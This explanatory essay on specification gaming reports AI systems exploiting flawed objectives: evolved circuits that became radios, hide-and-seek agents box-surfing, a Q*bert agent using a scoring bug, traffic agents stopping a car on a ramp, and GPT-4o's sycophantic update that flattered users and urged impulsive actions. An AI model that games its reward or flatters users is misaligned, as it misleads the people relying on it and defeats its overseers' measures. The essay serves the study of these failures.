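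With the corrected score, a population of 50 circuits evolved for 5,000 generations. At five seconds a test, the testing took about two weeks, and the whole experiment took two to three weeks. The output looked right by generation 3,500, and the last stray spikes had gone by about generation 4,100. The search ran without Thompson's attention while he worked on a different project, and no combination of settings could damage the chip. The experiment used physical hardware but kept two advantages of simulation, free exploration and easy repetition.

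Finding out how the circuit worked was much harder. Thompson repeatedly picked a cell, fixed its output at a constant value and checked whether performance suffered. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered. A few of these had no connected path to the circuit's output, yet fixing one of them severely disrupted the circuit. They must have influenced the output in some other way, perhaps through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

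Automatic search had produced the circuit in two or three weeks. By 1999, after three years of occasional study, the investigators had worked out how most of the circuit shaped its final output, but not how it measured time. The circuit was completely inactive while the input was high, yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input falling, it responded correctly to how long the input had been high. The investigators could not reproduce this in a simulation or with separate chips. They ruled out self-heating and stray pulses, and suspected that some unintended capacitance was slowly charging or discharging.

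The circuit was also sensitive to its surroundings, though less so than it is reputed to be. Thompson found that it worked perfectly across the 10 °C range it had experienced while evolving. It began to make errors when he warmed it to 43 °C with a light bulb or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the windows on a chilly evening. Lehman and colleagues describe a narrower tolerance, writing that it worked only at the specific temperature of the laboratory. When Thompson moved the final population to another part of the same chip, the best circuit lost about 7% of its score. Another member of the population was already within 0.1% of perfect there, and another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

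### An oscillator that turned out to be a radio

Paul Layzell wanted to make a 25 kHz oscillator from ten transistors, without the usual capacitors. He built a board on which a computer could connect the transistors in any combination, and used artificial evolution to select the connections. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes the results.

Layzell first rewarded only the frequency and strength of an oscillation. This did not work, because a random network of transistors almost never oscillates and the search had nothing to build on. He therefore rewarded the strength of any output signal, even noise. For signals above 60 Hz, the score was

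$$\text{fitness} = a + k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\,\bigl(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\bigr)$$

Here a is the average strength of the signal and f is its average frequency. The fraction compares the lowest and highest frequencies in 20 samples taken over two milliseconds, so it rewards a steady signal. At or below 60 Hz, only the strength counted. Layzell had chosen that limit to exclude the 50 Hz hum of the British mains supply, so he had already anticipated one way a circuit could pick up a signal from its surroundings.

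Of 20 runs, 10 produced proper oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their signals were weak and their frequency kept jumping. These circuits were amplifying radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory instead of oscillating by themselves. Over two milliseconds, the radio signals were steady enough to earn a good score.

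The formula helps to explain this, because the equipment converted the target frequency of 25 kHz to 3 volts. If the score counted strength in volts, a steady signal at exactly that frequency earned 3 points for frequency. A genuine oscillator with a strength of 100 millivolts would then score 3.1, and a circuit that picked up a 30-millivolt signal from elsewhere would score 3.03. At about the right frequency, a circuit that received its signal therefore scored almost as well as one that generated it.

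A radio needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The circuits used metal tracks on the circuit board as the aerial and an open electronic switch as the input. Bird and Layzell confirmed the switch's role partly by moving a hand near the board, which raised the output voltage of many of the non-oscillating circuits. The voltage fell again if the person was electrically earthed. They do not say how long the investigation took. The oscilloscope would have shown quickly that something was wrong, but Boing Boing's *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio* (2002) quoted a press report that the team found the aerial only after exhaustive testing. Even then, nobody knew how the circuits had come to use it.

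Other circuits depended on the laboratory in odder ways. In earlier experiments, some worked only while Layzell was measuring them, because current flowed to earth through the oscilloscope. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, but worked again once the computer reloaded them. Replacing the transistors with supposedly identical ones could shift the frequency by up to 30%.

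These results are strong evidence that gaming has causes other than bad simulators. Layzell's experiment used real physics, but its score didn't distinguish an oscillator from a receiver, just as Sims's first score didn't distinguish walking from falling. Bird and Layzell also argue that a simulation could not in practice have produced the radio, because programmers include only the parts of the world they think are relevant. Nobody simulating ten transistors would have added the radio noise from a computer across the room. A real environment can therefore offer exploits that a simulated one lacks, although it also rules out those that depend on impossible physics.

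The objection is still partly right about numbers. Simulator faults are easy to exploit and the results are funny, so simulator exploits probably make up a larger share of well-known examples than of gaming in general. Laboratory conditions also differ greatly from those in a hospital or on a website. Thompson and Layzell had automatic scoring, harmless failures and as many attempts as they had time for. Their experiments show that gaming can happen outside a simulator, but not how often it happens where mistakes have serious consequences and nobody inspects the result closely.

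### Gaming or just a surprise?

A strange solution can be legitimate, so not every strange result here is specification gaming. A useful check is whether the designers would still call the result a success after learning how it worked.

Sims's fallers and twitchers, Krcah's towers and somersaulters, Cheney's vibrating robots and Feldt's aircraft brakes all fail this check. So do the lens, the carbon atoms and the underground maps. The classification is the same whether the fault was in the score or the physics, though the distinction matters for fixing it.

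Thompson's chip did what he wanted, which was to tell two tones apart. Lehman and colleagues likewise place it among valid solutions that went beyond what the experimenters expected, along with a simulated six-legged robot that had to walk without its feet touching the ground. The researchers thought this impossible, but the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The behaviour looks at least as silly as a falling tower, yet it was exactly what they had asked for. Anyone who collected examples of specification gaming by looking for absurdity would probably include the robot and miss the underground maps.

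Whether the chip counts as specification gaming depends on what the designer intended. Thompson had deliberately removed the usual rules of circuit design to see what evolution would do with the raw behaviour of the silicon, and he thought nobody could reasonably expect the circuit to cope with temperatures it had never been exposed to. A manufacturer would want the same design to work on every chip and in any weather, and would therefore see a circuit with a perfect score that relied on the quirks of one corner of one chip as a clear case of gaming. To make such circuits practical, Thompson planned to change the test by scoring each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages.

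As an attempt to build an oscillator, the radio was a fairly pure example of gaming, since a circuit with no oscillation of its own earned a high score for oscillating. Bird and Layzell then judged it by a different purpose and treated it as a success, because they were interested in how evolution produces new senses and their circuits had acquired one that nobody designed. They considered it only the second device ever to have constructed a new sensor in this way. The circuit and its score are the same under both descriptions, so they can't be used to decide which description is right.

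## Hide-and-seek and Q*bert: free search over many cheap runs

Thompson's chip went through about 250,000 tests in two weeks. OpenAI's simulated hide-and-seek game, published in 2019, could run that many rounds in about four minutes, and one exploit appeared only after hundreds of millions of rounds.

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), one to three hiders play against one to three seekers in an area with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Players can grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. At each step, the hiders gain a point if all of them are hidden and lose a point if a seeker sees any of them. The seekers get the opposite score. A round, or episode, lasts 240 steps. For the first 40%, the seekers cannot move and nobody scores, which gives the hiders time to prepare. Neither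 team is rewarded directly for using the boxes or ramps.

Both teams learned by playing each other, and each new strategy gave the other team a new problem to solve.

| Episodes so far (approximate) | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders build forts from boxes and lock them in place |
| 100 million | Seekers push ramps up to the forts and jump in |
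| 110 million | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them |
| 380 million | Seekers "surf" to the forts on top of boxes |
| Later | Hiders lock every box before they build |

The researchers had expected the fourth stage to be the last. To surf, a seeker brings a box to a locked ramp, climbs the ramp, steps onto the box and grabs it. The program lets players move themselves even when they are off the ground, and a grabbed box moves with the player. The seeker therefore rides the box across the floor and jumps into the fort.

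Packt Hub, a technology news site, reproduced OpenAI's list of other surprises. Hiders exploited the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers found that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle launched them into the air. In rare cases, hiders ran away with a box indefinitely. The researchers stopped this by taking 10 points from players who strayed too far outside an 18-metre square. The published episode counts cover only the six main stages, so it is hard to tell how much search it took to find these other exploits.

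Endless running is clearly specification gaming, since the hiders stay hidden but the agents are no longer playing hide-and-seek. Box surfing is a less clear case, because a surfing seeker does find the hiders, and Baker and colleagues count surfing among the six strategies that demonstrate tool use. But they also list it among the unwanted behaviours they hope future environments will prevent.

### A bug in Q\*bert

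In the video game Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, avoiding enemies and changing each cube's colour by landing on it. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) tested a simple evolution strategy on Q\*bert and seven other Atari games. An evolution strategy is a kind of artificial evolution, and this one repeatedly moves one set of neural network settings towards the mutated copies that score best.

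In one solution, the agent completed the first level and then jumped between platforms, apparently at random. The platforms began to blink, the second level did not start, and the score climbed to nearly a million before time ran out. The BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* reported that human players had apparently never found the bug. Another solution scored fewer points but was easier to understand. When an enemy was next to the agent, the agent jumped off the pyramid and the enemy followed. The enemy's death earned enough points to replace the life the agent had lost, and the agent then repeated the move.

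The bug was hard to find. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained three agents with their main settings and tested each in 30 games. The agents averaged 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137 points, so only the first can have been using the bug. After a fifth of the training time, no agent had averaged more than 8,000. Three agents trained with a more specialized evolution strategy also stayed below 13,000. Even the successful agent scored low in 22 of its 30 test games, which differed only in their starting conditions.

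### Why the number of attempts matters

The earlier formula for repeated runs, 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, also applies when p is the chance of finding an exploit in one episode and N is the number of episodes.

| Episodes | p = one in a million | p = one in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1 million | 63% | 1% |
| 10 million | over 99.99% | 9.5% |
| 380 million | almost 100% | 98% |

An experimenter who runs ten million episodes will almost certainly find some exploits that they would almost certainly have missed in 1,000. Hide-and-seek made runs of this size practical. The default set-up played 132 million episodes in 34 hours, or about 1,100 a second.

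The formula assumes p stays the same, but training changes it. Suppose surfing requires five moves in a row and an untrained seeker has a 1% chance of making each one. The chance of the whole sequence is then one in ten billion. If the seeker has already learned three of the moves because they are useful for something else, the chance rises to one in ten thousand. These numbers are invented, but seekers had been using ramps for well over 200 million episodes by the time surfing appeared.

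Training can also make an exploit harder to find. In the submarine game Seaquest, most of Chrabaszcz and colleagues' agents learned to dive to the bottom and shoot left and right until they ran out of oxygen. This scored much better than random play, and small changes to it rarely improved the score. More attempts do not widen the search if they are all nearly the same. Hide-and-seek likewise needed varied conditions as well as many episodes. When Baker and colleagues removed the walls, fixed the starting positions and had one hider play one seeker, only two stages of strategy appeared.

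Scale matters for exploits like box surfing, but some exploits need hardly any search. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) rewarded a simulated cleaning robot for squares where a sensor detected no dirt. The robot could hide dirt under a rug with a single action, while cleaning it up required picking it up, carrying it to a bin and dropping it in. After 500 episodes, the robot covered dirt and delivered none to the bin.

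### How one lucky hit becomes a habit

Finding an exploit once is not enough, because the agent also has to learn to repeat it. In the Q\*bert experiment, each generation consisted of 798 mutants, made by adding random noise to a network with about 1.7 million parameters. Each mutant played one game. The 50 best then determined the next parent through a weighted average, in which the mutant ranked i had weight

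$$w_i = \frac{\ln 50.5 - \ln i}{\sum_{j=1}^{50}(\ln 50.5 - \ln j)}$$

The best mutant gets about 8.2% of the total weight and the fiftieth about 0.02%. Only rank counts, so a mutant that scores a million has no more influence than one that narrowly comes first. A single lucky game therefore moves the parent about a twelfth of the way towards the lucky mutant. If the mutant's settings made the bug more likely, a few more of the next generation will trigger it and move the parent further in that direction. If the mutant was just lucky, the next generation will probably move the parent in a different direction.

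Reinforcement learning can amplify a rare exploit in a similar way. Suppose an exploit starts with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in an episode, and each update doubles its odds. After 10 updates it appears in 0.1% of episodes, after 20 in 51%, and after 25 in 97%. Someone who watched a few dozen episodes after each update would probably see nothing unusual for a long time, and then see the exploit in almost every episode. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found that language models learning to write code can also start gaming sooner if they make more attempts at each problem, though the timing varied between repeated runs.

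### What repetition gives the observer

Runs that take little compute also help people notice and understand an exploit. Someone who tested the successful Q\*bert agent in a single game would have had a 73% chance of seeing a low score and nothing strange. With ten games, the chance of missing the bug falls to about 4%. Once the researchers had seen it, they could film it and show other people.

Video was particularly useful in hide-and-seek, where one team's gain is the other's loss and it is hard to tell from the score what either has learned. Baker and colleagues also measured how far players moved the boxes, but seekers surfing on boxes increased that distance only slightly. The problem is much clearer in video of a seeker gliding across the floor on a box.

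Researchers cannot always trace an exploit to its cause. Baker and colleagues traced surfing to the rule that let players push themselves along in mid-air, but Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why the Q\*bert platforms blinked. Warren Davis, who worked on the original arcade game, told the BBC that it didn't look right, but he did not know the version the researchers had used and doubted that the arcade version would behave the same way.

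Researchers can also change one thing and train again. In a variant of hide-and-seek, the seekers scored by collecting food, and the researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around it. Instead, while the seekers could not move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and walled them in with boxes. They did this even though the game penalized hiders for going too close to the outer walls. When the researchers removed the penalty, the same trick appeared in half the training time, and one hider now stayed in the corner with the seekers.

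These comparisons are convincing only if nothing else changes. Osei retrained the cleaning robot with a penalty for covering dirt or failing to deliver it, and it stopped using the rug and delivered two of the four pieces. But the retrained robot also learned from demonstrations of proper cleaning, so the penalty may not fully explain the improvement. It was also still carrying a piece of dirt when the test ended, which the sensor counted as clean.

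*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a similar cycle as the usual way to correct a reward. A designer writes a reward, trains an agent, watches what it does, edits the reward and trains again. The paper calls this process slow and ad hoc. It would be much slower if every failed attempt involved real traffic or patients.

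### Larger networks and longer training

If exploits take search to find, agents that search better should game their specifications more. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, using nine faulty proxy rewards in four simulated environments. They compared small neural networks with ones with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters, training each on the proxy and measuring the true reward separately.

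| Environment | Proxies tested | True reward fell | Fell suddenly as networks grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Covid restrictions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin for a diabetic patient | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one traffic task, the true aim was to shorten journeys, but the proxy rewarded the average speed of all cars. Small networks let a self-driving car merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the highway could drive faster, but the passengers in the stopped car never arrived.

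Longer training had a similar effect in a version of Riverraid that rewarded survival but did too little to discourage jerky flying. The proxy and the true reward improved together at first, and then the true reward fell. Larger networks had not caused this decline with the same proxy, so size and training time are not interchangeable. Some Riverraid agents also found a simulator bug that held the plane still at the start of a level while the game continued, which let them survive without shooting.

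It is debatable whether all five falls in true reward are gaming. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because they had chosen the patient's costs as the true objective. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) later used the same simulator with health as the true objective and the cost of insulin as the proxy. The traffic example is much stronger, because nobody wants a car to stay on a ramp forever.

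Later studies support Pan's results only in part. Laidlaw and colleagues confirmed that optimizing a proxy can do great damage in the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulators, but they did not test whether larger networks do more damage. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also uses these simulators to test a remedy. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), however, larger language models did better on an independent measure of quality. On training time, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that a rule for stopping early prevented the true reward from falling in every simulated case, but gave up an average of 10–44% of the reward. Shihab (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, studied 15 simulated environments and found that the design of the reward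 significantly affected how often gaming occurred.

### How deployed systems limit search

A system that learns only from old records will probably miss exploits that don't appear in them. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that training on fixed data might prevent reward hacking, though they did not test this. This protection is weakest against exploits already common in the records. It also weakens if a company releases a system, collects new records and trains the next version on them, because the search then continues from one release to the next.

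Small live experiments allow few attempts. A trial with 1,000 patients has only a 0.1% chance of finding an exploit that occurs once in a million attempts. But a website with ten million visits a day could experiment on 1% of them and reach a million attempts in ten days, which gives a 63% chance. An experiment also searches more widely if it varies what people see instead of comparing two fixed versions.

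Developers can also penalize a system for departing from a known policy. The usual penalty compares the probabilities that the old and new policies give to each action. Laidlaw and colleagues tested it against a penalty based on how often each policy reaches a given situation and takes a given action there. The table shows the median true reward from five training runs, where numbers closer to zero are better.

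| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, usual penalty | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy, penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |

Both penalties prevented the worst results, but in the pandemic and insulin tasks the usual one did not really improve on the known policy. Comparing single actions can fail, as the insulin task shows. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time looks almost the same as the old one, but over many doses the patient's blood sugar can drift far outside the healthy range.

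The formula for the penalty also matters. If the known policy uses an exploit once in a thousand times and a new policy uses it every time, the usual measure, KL divergence, gives a penalty of ln(1,000), or about 6.9, before the developer scales it. If the known policy uses the exploit only once in a million times, the penalty just doubles, to about 13.8. For the same change, the square root of the chi-squared divergence, which Laidlaw and colleagues recommend instead, rises from about 32 to 1,000.

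Either way, somebody has to choose the penalty's weight. The table gives the results for the best weight for each kind of penalty, which the researchers could identify because they knew the true reward, but developers of a deployed system usually don't know it. A penalty also doesn't prevent exploits that the known policy already uses, and as *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out, weaker optimization does not repair an unreliable reward.

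The harm from failure strongly limits experiments when a mistake breaks a machine or injures a patient, because operators have good reason to stop. The limit is weaker when the harm is gradual or falls on people the operator does not hear from. An automatic rule that stops an experiment when the score drops does not help either, because an exploit raises the score.

None of these limits applies to search done before release. A developer can train a controller over millions of simulated episodes and then install it in a real machine that never explores. Behaviors that depend on a simulator bug will probably fail in that machine, but others can still work. Stopping a car on a ramp, for example, also raises the average speed of real traffic.

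## Three deployed systems: a health-care risk score, Facebook's feed and GPT-4o

People who deal with a deployed system seldom know what score it optimizes, but three have become well documented: software that US hospitals use to choose patients for extra care, the ranking of posts on Facebook, and an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. Researchers with unusually good data exposed the hospital software, leaked documents exposed Facebook's ranking, and users complained about the GPT-4o update within days.

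### A risk score that predicted cost

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs more attention from nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to decide who would benefit most. Such tools score about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used tool in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. The tool used a year of a patient's insurance claims, with race left out, to predict how much the patient's care would cost the following year. Hospitals wanted to know who would need the most care, and predicted cost served as a proxy for that need.

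The researchers obtained scores for 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. They compared each score R with the patient's actual costs C and actual health H in the year that the score was about. Their main measure of health was the number of active chronic conditions, and they checked it against blood pressure, blood sugar and other test results. The score treats the two groups alike on cost, or on health, if

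$$E[C \mid R, \text{Black}] = E[C \mid R, \text{white}] \qquad\text{or}\qquad E[H \mid R, \text{Black}] = E[H \mid R, \text{white}]$$

The first equation roughly held, as Black patients at the median score went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. The second equation did not hold. At the 97th percentile, above which the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8.

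Both results are possible because spending depends on access to care as well as on illness. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients. The paper suggests several reasons, including transport, competing demands from work, distrust of the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. In a simplified example where costs rise in proportion to illness but are 20% lower for Black patients, a white patient with 3.8 conditions would cost as much as a Black patient with 4.75, and a perfect predictor of cost would give them the same score. Better prediction can't close this gap, because the model predicts cost instead of illness.

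Obermeyer and colleagues tested this by training three new models on the same patients and inputs, changing only what each model predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| What the model predicted | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
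| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

This comparison is as clean as most of those in simulators. Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected, and captured more of the illness but less of the spending. A more famous figure from the paper, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation that swapped healthier white patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. That figure measures the size of the gap, and a hospital that only changed the label from cost to illness should not expect such a large rise.

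The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the researchers and the company replaced future cost with an index that combined cost and health, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

The people using the score could not easily notice this. Doctors reviewed the records of patients above the 55th percentile and could enrol them, but they corrected only a small part of the bias. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores and 26.9% if they had chosen those whom a model predicted to be sickest. Doctors missed most of the bias because they consider one patient at a time, and no single score looks wrong. The pattern appears only when someone sorts thousands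 of patients by score and compares their health.

The industry's own checks could not have found the problem either. The Society of Actuaries had compared the ten most widely used tools, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. That test used the same proxy as the training, so a tool could pass it perfectly and still miss the sickest patients. The hospital's medical records provided a second measure, as the hidden game scores did in the Atari experiments, but apparently nobody had compared it with the risk scores.

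At least six years passed between the earliest scores in the data and the paper's publication in October 2019. Obermeyer and colleagues stress how rare their access was. Companies normally keep such software private, so outsiders can document a disparity but have to guess at its cause. These researchers had the inputs, the scores, the target the model predicted and the patients' later health, and they did the whole analysis before contacting the manufacturer. With that kind of access, a later method in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* needed only 1,024 patients to identify the least biased of the three targets.

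The risk score had only one of the four features that make gaming easy to see in simulation, an explicit objective. People in the industry knew that such tools predicted cost. But the model learned from old records and did not explore. Although it scored a great many patients, nobody was rerunning it under different conditions, and its output was a number that looked plausible. The explicit objective was not enough to expose the problem, but it made the problem easy to explain and fix once someone had found it.

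### Meaningful social interactions

Health-care costs already differed from medical need before anyone trained a model on them. On Facebook, the gap between the company's metric and its goal seems to have grown as people learned what the company was rewarding.

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the feed would put more weight on interaction between friends and family. Research had suggested that passively watching video was worse for people's well-being, and he expected users to spend less time on the site but get more out of it. The company called its measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. According to the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), an internal points system gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant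 comment or a reshare with text. Multipliers adjusted the points depending on whether the people involved were friends, group members or strangers.

This measure could give a high score to arguments between strangers, which weren't the kind of interaction Zuckerberg had said he wanted. For example, the online publisher BuzzFeed posted a list called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which received 16,000 comments and 13,000 shares. Many of the comments attacked BuzzFeed or were part of arguments about race. If every comment counted as significant, and every share as the lower-scoring kind, the post earned 545,000 points before multipliers, the same as 545,000 likes.

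Facebook received early warnings about the new ranking, mostly from inside the company. In the summer of 2018 it surveyed users repeatedly and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the ranking rewarded divisive material and that his staff felt pressure to produce it. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that a political party in Poland had shifted from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, which they attributed to the new ranking. Parties in Spain told the company that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

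Much of this evidence is weaker than it sounds. BuzzFeed had lost traffic after the change, so it had a reason to complain. A party that runs a nasty campaign may prefer to blame an algorithm for it. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a security firm's finding that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose 43%, but the rise followed clashes over Catalan independence, which would have made people angry anyway.

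Facebook's own experiments are more convincing, because the company could change the ranking and measure the effect. One part of the ranking formula boosted posts that were likely to attract comments and shares as they were reshared from one user to the next. In early tests, weakening this boost for political and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those two categories in spring 2020.

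A second set of tests concerned emoji reactions. Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in the Washington Post that Facebook had counted each one, including the angry face, as five likes since 2017. One employee asked whether this would fill the feed with more controversial than agreeable content (Nieman Lab, 2021). In 2019 Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction in stages, reaching zero in September 2020. The data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence, while their activity on the site did not change.

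Facebook altered other weights at about the same time, so the angry face may not have caused all of the harm. *Let Me Rewrite That For You*, a critique on the technology site Techdirt, also objects that the Post's headline singles out anger when the company had weighted all the new emoji alike. The totals support this objection. An internal document from 2020 counted 429 million angry reactions a week and 11 billion "love" reactions, so with equal weights, love earned posts about 25 times as many points as anger. Anger mattered because it was concentrated on the worst posts and because its meaning was ambiguous. Zuckerberg had once encouraged users to click the angry face to show that they disliked something, and the ranking then showed them more of the same.

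The most literal exploit involved comments. Until the changes of September 2020, a comment consisting of "yes" or a single full stop counted as much as 15 likes, and people posted such comments to push material up the feed. This would fit in a list of cases from simulators, because the rule can be stated in one line, an easy trick satisfies it, and the result is clearly not a meaningful interaction.

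Facebook's penalties for bad posts had a fault too. The company could halve a post's score, which was enough to push an average post, with a few hundred points, far down the feed. But Facebook had set no upper limit on scores, and a few posts reached a billion. It would have had to halve such a score about 22 times to bring it down to the average. A Facebook data scientist discovered the missing limit only in 2019.

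About 14 months after the ranking change, Nieman Lab reported a study by the tracking company NewsWhip, which found that divisive topics were doing well and that angry reactions dominated many pages. But Nieman Lab also noted that this content might have risen without the algorithm's help. To judge the algorithm's role, outsiders needed the weights and the test results, and Facebook published neither. In 2017 it had told a reporter that it weighted reactions "a little more than likes".

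The details came out because Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave internal documents to US regulators. The Wall Street Journal published its article in September 2021, three years and eight months after the ranking change. Facebook's formal reply, *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (Clegg, 2021), dealt with the newspaper's whole series and did not discuss the weights. Nick Clegg, a Facebook vice president, called it "just plain false" that the company ignored inconvenient research, and said that some proposed fixes had worse side effects than the problems they addressed. A spokesman told the Journal that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, which is surely true, but the claim in the documents was much narrower. Lars Backstrom, an engineering vice president, came closest to the point when he said that any optimization would get "exploited or taken advantage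 of" in some ways.

Facebook's feed had more of the four features than the risk score, but people outside the company could not see all of them. The weights were explicit, but only employees could see them. Publishers and political parties did much of the exploration. They lost very little when a post failed and could try again the same day, and the company could run experiments on a huge number of users. Some of the results were absurd, such as the one-character comments, but an angry political post looks like something people might have written anyway.

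### An update that flattered its users

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. Users noticed that ChatGPT agreed with them constantly, even in potentially harmful situations, according to the news report *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its 'sychophant-y' ChatGPT update*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the model had become "too sycophant-y and annoying". On Sunday night, 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

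Sycophancy is the usual name for this behaviour. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) defines it as adapting answers to please users even when those answers are flawed or incorrect, and notes that researchers use the word loosely. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that besides complimenting users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

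OpenAI intended GPT-4o to be a helpful assistant, and its published guidelines for its models explicitly discouraged sycophancy. The reward combined separate signals for things such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answer. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

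A simple calculation shows how a new signal can do this. Let P be the main reward, U the signal from users' thumbs and w the weight on the users:

$$R = (1-w)\,P + w\,U$$

Suppose a candid answer scores 1 point more than a flattering one on P and 2 points less on U. Its overall lead is then (1 − w) − 2w, or 1 − 3w. At w = 0.2 it leads by 0.4, and at w = 0.4 it trails by 0.2. Once w exceeds 1/3, training pushes the model toward the flattering answer instead. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published its weights.

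Similar arithmetic could explain why the company did not anticipate the problem. It had tested several changes separately, including changes to memory and the use of fresher data, and each had looked beneficial. If the candid answer leads by 0.4 and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.15, it stays ahead by 0.25 after any one change but falls behind by 0.05 after all three.

OpenAI also tested the combined model before release. The standard evaluations looked fine, but none of those that could block a release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluation and trial results and released it.

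The user trial was not fully independent of the training. Such trials look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, and the model had just been trained with a reward for thumbs-up. The actuaries made a similar mistake when they judged cost predictors by how well they predicted cost. The testers' impressions came from a different source, and OpenAI says in hindsight that the testers were noticing something its metrics missed.

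The GPT-4o case is almost the opposite of the risk score. The reward was hidden and learned at least partly from human judgements, so even its owners could not read it as they could the rules of a boat-racing game. But the model could try many answers in training without risk to anyone, ChatGPT produced a vast number of conversations, and anyone could recognise grovelling without special access. Users could also compare the new version with the one they had used the week before, which probably helped.

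The cause of GPT-4o's sycophancy was harder to establish. Everything the public knows about the thumbs signal comes from OpenAI, which called its explanation an "early assessment" and said only that the changes "may have played a part". Later accounts are more definite. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* says the company attributed the problem to overtraining on users' short-term reactions. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, did say that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The explanation is plausible, but nobody outside OpenAI has tested it, because outsiders could not retrain the model without the new signal the way Obermeyer and colleagues had retrained the risk model with a new label.

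### The flattery that users don't report

Later research suggests that sycophancy is harder to catch than the speed of the GPT-4o episode might imply. In March 2026 Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford University published a study in *Science* of 11 models from several companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave the models real requests for personal advice and compared their answers with people's. According to Lee (2026), in the Korean essay *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* ("What is AI sycophancy?"), people endorsed the asker's behaviour 39% of the time, and the models did so 49 percentage points more often on average.

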